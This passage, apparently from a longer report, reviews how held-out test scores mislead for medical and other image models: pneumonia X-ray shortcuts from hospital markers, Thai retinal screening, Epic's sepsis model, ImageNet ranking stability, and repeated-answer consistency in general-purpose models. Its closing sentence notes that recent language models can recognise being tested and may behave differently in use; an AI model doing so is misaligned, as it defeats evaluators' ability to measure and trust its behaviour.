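In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained CNNs on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital, and also tested them on X-rays from Indiana University's network. They measured AUC, the chance that a model rates a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it, which is 0.5 for guessing. The model trained at NIH scored 0.750 on new NIH X-rays and 0.695 at Mount Sinai. The one trained at Mount Sinai scored 0.802 there and 0.717 at NIH. Neither did significantly worse at Indiana than at its own site, but Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, too few to rule out a moderate drop.

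The largest drop came from a network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays together. It scored 0.931 on held-out X-rays from both and 0.815 at Indiana. Much of the 0.931 came from telling the two hospitals apart. The share of X-rays labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at NIH, so 91.5% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and 79.9% of the other X-rays came from NIH. A program that knew only which hospital each X-ray came from would therefore have an AUC of about

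0.915 × 0.799 + 0.252/2 ≈ 0.86

where 0.252 is the chance that both X-rays come from the same hospital, which forces the program to guess. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a program. They also trained a network to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai, partly because technicians place a metal marker in the corner of the image.

Knowing which hospital an X-ray came from doesn't help distinguish between patients at that hospital. The combined network scored only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's X-rays alone and 0.733 on NIH's, so its 0.815 at Indiana was no worse than its performance at the hospitals whose X-rays it was trained on. The drop from 0.931 to 0.815 came mainly from an inflated test score rather than from difficulty with Indiana's X-rays.

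To check the cause, Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied only how common pneumonia was at each hospital.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC on held-out X-rays | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

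When pneumonia was equally common at both hospitals, the held-out score predicted the Indiana score well. When it was more common at one, the held-out score rose and the Indiana score seems to have fallen, although each Indiana figure is uncertain by about 0.09. A similar experiment could settle Noyan's dispute with Mohanty and colleagues over PlantVillage. For X-rays, the results support Noyan's view that the link between an image's label and where it was taken matters.

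The premise that a model must recognise disease to score highly failed most clearly. The labels were also inconsistent, because X-rays from Mount Sinai were labelled positive even if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

More recent results also raise doubts about labels. *Accurate and intelligent diagnosis of pediatric pneumonia* compares four types of network on a public collection of X-rays from Guangzhou and on X-rays from a hospital in Hainan. Doctors in Hainan based the labels on pathogen tests, X-rays and clinical signs. Average F1 was up to 0.19 lower on the Hainan X-rays. The hospital and the labelling method both differed, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

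### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Thailand has about 1,500 ophthalmologists for some 4.5 million people with diabetes, which can damage the retina and cause blindness. This shortage, like that of extension officers, makes an automated tool attractive. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) describes a test on 25,326 photos from the national screening programme. All of them were "gradable", so the test left out photos too poor to judge, although a clinic would still have to deal with the patients in those photos.

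In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics that used Google's system. They found that conditions in the clinics affected both the system's performance and the nurses' work. They also found that the nurses' ability to assess the photos varied, though most felt comfortable judging whether the disease was present. The nurses would therefore have had trouble catching the system's errors reliably. These findings cast doubt on both the premise about representative photos and the premise about users.

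A larger study, Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues' *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, had better results. It followed 7,651 patients, and the system was 94.7% accurate at identifying sight-threatening disease. Clinics referred 31.5% of the patients to a specialist, for reasons including disease and unusable photos. Regional specialists also checked every image.

The study shows that such a system can be accurate in ordinary clinics. It ran from December 2018 to March 2020, before Beede and colleagues published their findings, so it doesn't show that Google later fixed the problems they described. The referrals and specialist checks also gave patients a protection that most farmers using a plant app don't have.

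### Predicting sepsis

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 the medical records software company Epic Systems released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63, much lower than Epic had reported. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 across external studies.

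The label was one reason for the difference. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considers imprecise, though he says its analysis wasn't wrong. The model also used antibiotics to make its predictions. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a model can score well by following the doctor's decisions without giving a useful warning. The premise about labels failed here, and the premise about what a high score requires probably did too.

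Epic released a second version in 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, it is trained at each hospital on Sepsis-3, a clinical definition based on signs of infection and organ damage. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits. The last column of the table uses a threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases.

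| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Flagged patients who developed sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 20% |

The first version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 at the same four places, and the new one scored higher at each. The comparison favours the new version somewhat, because Wong and colleagues also used Sepsis-3 to decide who had sepsis. Sepsis-3 counts only patients whom doctors tested and treated for infection, so a case doctors missed counts as no sepsis. Visual labels for cassava have the same weakness when an infection causes no symptoms.

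MetroHealth had a higher AUC than Oregon, but a smaller share of its flagged patients developed sepsis because sepsis was much rarer there. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 on a 100-point scale, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more cases or get many more false alarms.

The last column counts each hospital visit once, but nurses have to respond to individual alerts. Staff would have to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within the next 12 hours. The test also left out 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, because the patients met the definition within an hour of arriving and had no blood count yet. The scores don't cover these patients, just as a farm app's scores don't cover the photos it rejects.

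Better labels and local training appear to have helped, though Wong and colleagues didn't test the new model without local training. Epic told them in August 2025 that more than 100 health organisations were still using the original version.

### When rankings survive

A held-out score can be a poor estimate of accuracy in use and still help a developer choose between models. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, made new test sets for two standard collections of everyday photos, copying the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, but the order of the models hardly changed. AlexNet, one of the networks that Mohanty and colleagues had trained on leaves, fell from 56.5% to 44.0% on ImageNet and stayed in 64th place. The relationship on ImageNet was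 roughly

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

with both accuracies in percent. An extra point on the original test therefore went with slightly more than a point on the new one. If developers had merely tuned their models to the old test photos, the later models should have gained less on the new ones. Recht and colleagues think that the new photos were slightly harder.

The pattern also holds for some larger changes. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared more than 3,000 models on original and new data. After accuracy was rescaled to spread out scores near 0% and 100%, a straight line fitted most of the results closely. R², which is 1 for a perfect fit, was 0.98 for satellite images from later years and 0.88 for pretrained models on wildlife photos from new cameras. Such a line gives researchers the baseline b(h) they need to measure a robustness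 gain.

This is good evidence that progress on a benchmark can be useful elsewhere. But the pattern did not hold for slides of breast tissue from a new hospital. Models with 95% accuracy at the original hospitals scored from about 50%, the level of guessing, to 95% at the new one. Miller and colleagues attribute the shift between hospitals largely to differences in how they stain and photograph the tissue.

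Higher lab scores also failed to predict higher field scores for the seven models that Mooraj and colleagues trained only on lab photos of plants. The rank correlation between the models' lab and field scores is −0.93, where −1 would be a complete reversal. Seven models are a small sample, and the diseases missing from the lab photos may have favoured the generative vision-language models. Still, a developer who chose the model with the best lab score would have chosen one of the worst for the field.

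Wrong labels can help cause such a reversal. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region partly predicted the label. When the researchers also corrupted many labels and trained the networks until they fitted every label, the networks with higher accuracy on the original data did worse on new data. With correct labels, or when training stopped earlier, the usual positive relationship returned. More data can make the problem worse, because even a small error rate then produces many wrong labels to memorise.

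PlantVillage meets both conditions, since its backgrounds partly predict the label and many of its maize labels leave out gray leaf spot. Unlike the label errors that Sanyal and colleagues added, these omissions aren't random, so their effect could differ.

An overall correlation can also hide groups for which the ranking of models reverses. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained about 1,800 models on several collections of chest X-rays and tested them on X-rays from another hospital system (*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*). The correlation between accuracy on the original X-rays and accuracy on the new ones was 0.86. They then used a program to search for X-rays on which the relationship reversed, and found a subset of 55,000 out of 71,433 with a correlation of −0.60. Models with better overall results did worse on patients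 with certain conditions of the lining of the lungs.

Salaudeen and colleagues used separate models for the search and the final check, so the reversal isn't just chance. But they were looking for groups that showed it, and in one collection of drawings and photos they found only a small one, about 6% of the images. Similarly, an update to a plant app could raise average accuracy while making diagnoses worse on one kind of farm.

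### General-purpose models

Chatbots and other general-purpose models answer so many kinds of question that no test can sample them all. Users also care whether a model is right every time, which an average score doesn't show. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times.

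The main score for a family is the chance that 16 answers, four to each variant, are all correct:

C(c₁,4)/C(6,4) × C(c₂,4)/C(6,4) × C(c₃,4)/C(6,4) × C(c₄,4)/C(6,4)

Here c₁ to c₄ are the numbers of correct answers out of six, and C(n,4) is the number of ways to choose four answers from n. A model that gets 23 of the 24 answers right has an accuracy of 96%, but its score for the family is 5/15, or 33%.

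The top five models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries but averaged 86% on this stricter score. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on single tries and 92.4% on the stricter score. If its errors had been independent, it would have got all 16 answers right only about 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶). Its higher actual score means that it tended to fail the same few questions every time.

Users who can't check an answer will find repeated errors harder to notice than random ones, because asking again gives the same kind of mistake. Asking a different model may not help much either. In 83 of the 122 families that at least two models failed, a single variant accounted for at least half of the wrong answers. Agreement between models is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, as it is between two plant apps trained on the same photos.

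Mistakes in reading an image accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning did little to prevent them. When Gemini 4 Carbon had less time to reason, its consistency score fell by 42 points on mathematical and symbolic questions but by only 3 on visual ones. Although counting mugs and recognising blight are different skills, this gives some reason to doubt that longer reasoning alone will fix diagnosis from photos.

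The 86% doesn't estimate how reliable these models are in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, and most of the pictures came from an image generator. Like PlantVillage, the test doesn't resemble a random sample of what users send, but it may be harder than ordinary questions, while PlantVillage was probably easier than users' photos.

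The test also lacks a fair human comparison for consistency, because nobody asked people to answer the variants or to answer the same question more than once. Individual people got 90.8% of the original questions right, which is below the top models' scores on single tries, even though the researchers had removed questions that fewer than three of four people solved. The results show that these models are less consistent than their usual scores suggest, but they don't show whether the models are less consistent than people.

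General-purpose models can learn shortcuts too. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) reports that misleading associations led large vision-language models to make mistakes, and that the best model at the time scored 37.9% on its test. Newer models may do better. The premises about representative tests and about users who can catch errors apply even more directly here, because people usually ask chatbots about things they don't already know.

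Other parts of the analogy are weaker. A leaf classifier has a fixed list of labels and a training set that its developers can search, so they can define an unseen class and look for leaked photos. Developers of a general-purpose model find it much harder to identify what is missing from its training data. But such a model can ask which crop is in the picture, request a clearer photo or look up a reference, so testing it on single answers may miss some of its ability. Recent language models, unlike leaf classifiers, can also sometimes recognise that they are being tested, so they may behave differently in use even if the test questions are representative.
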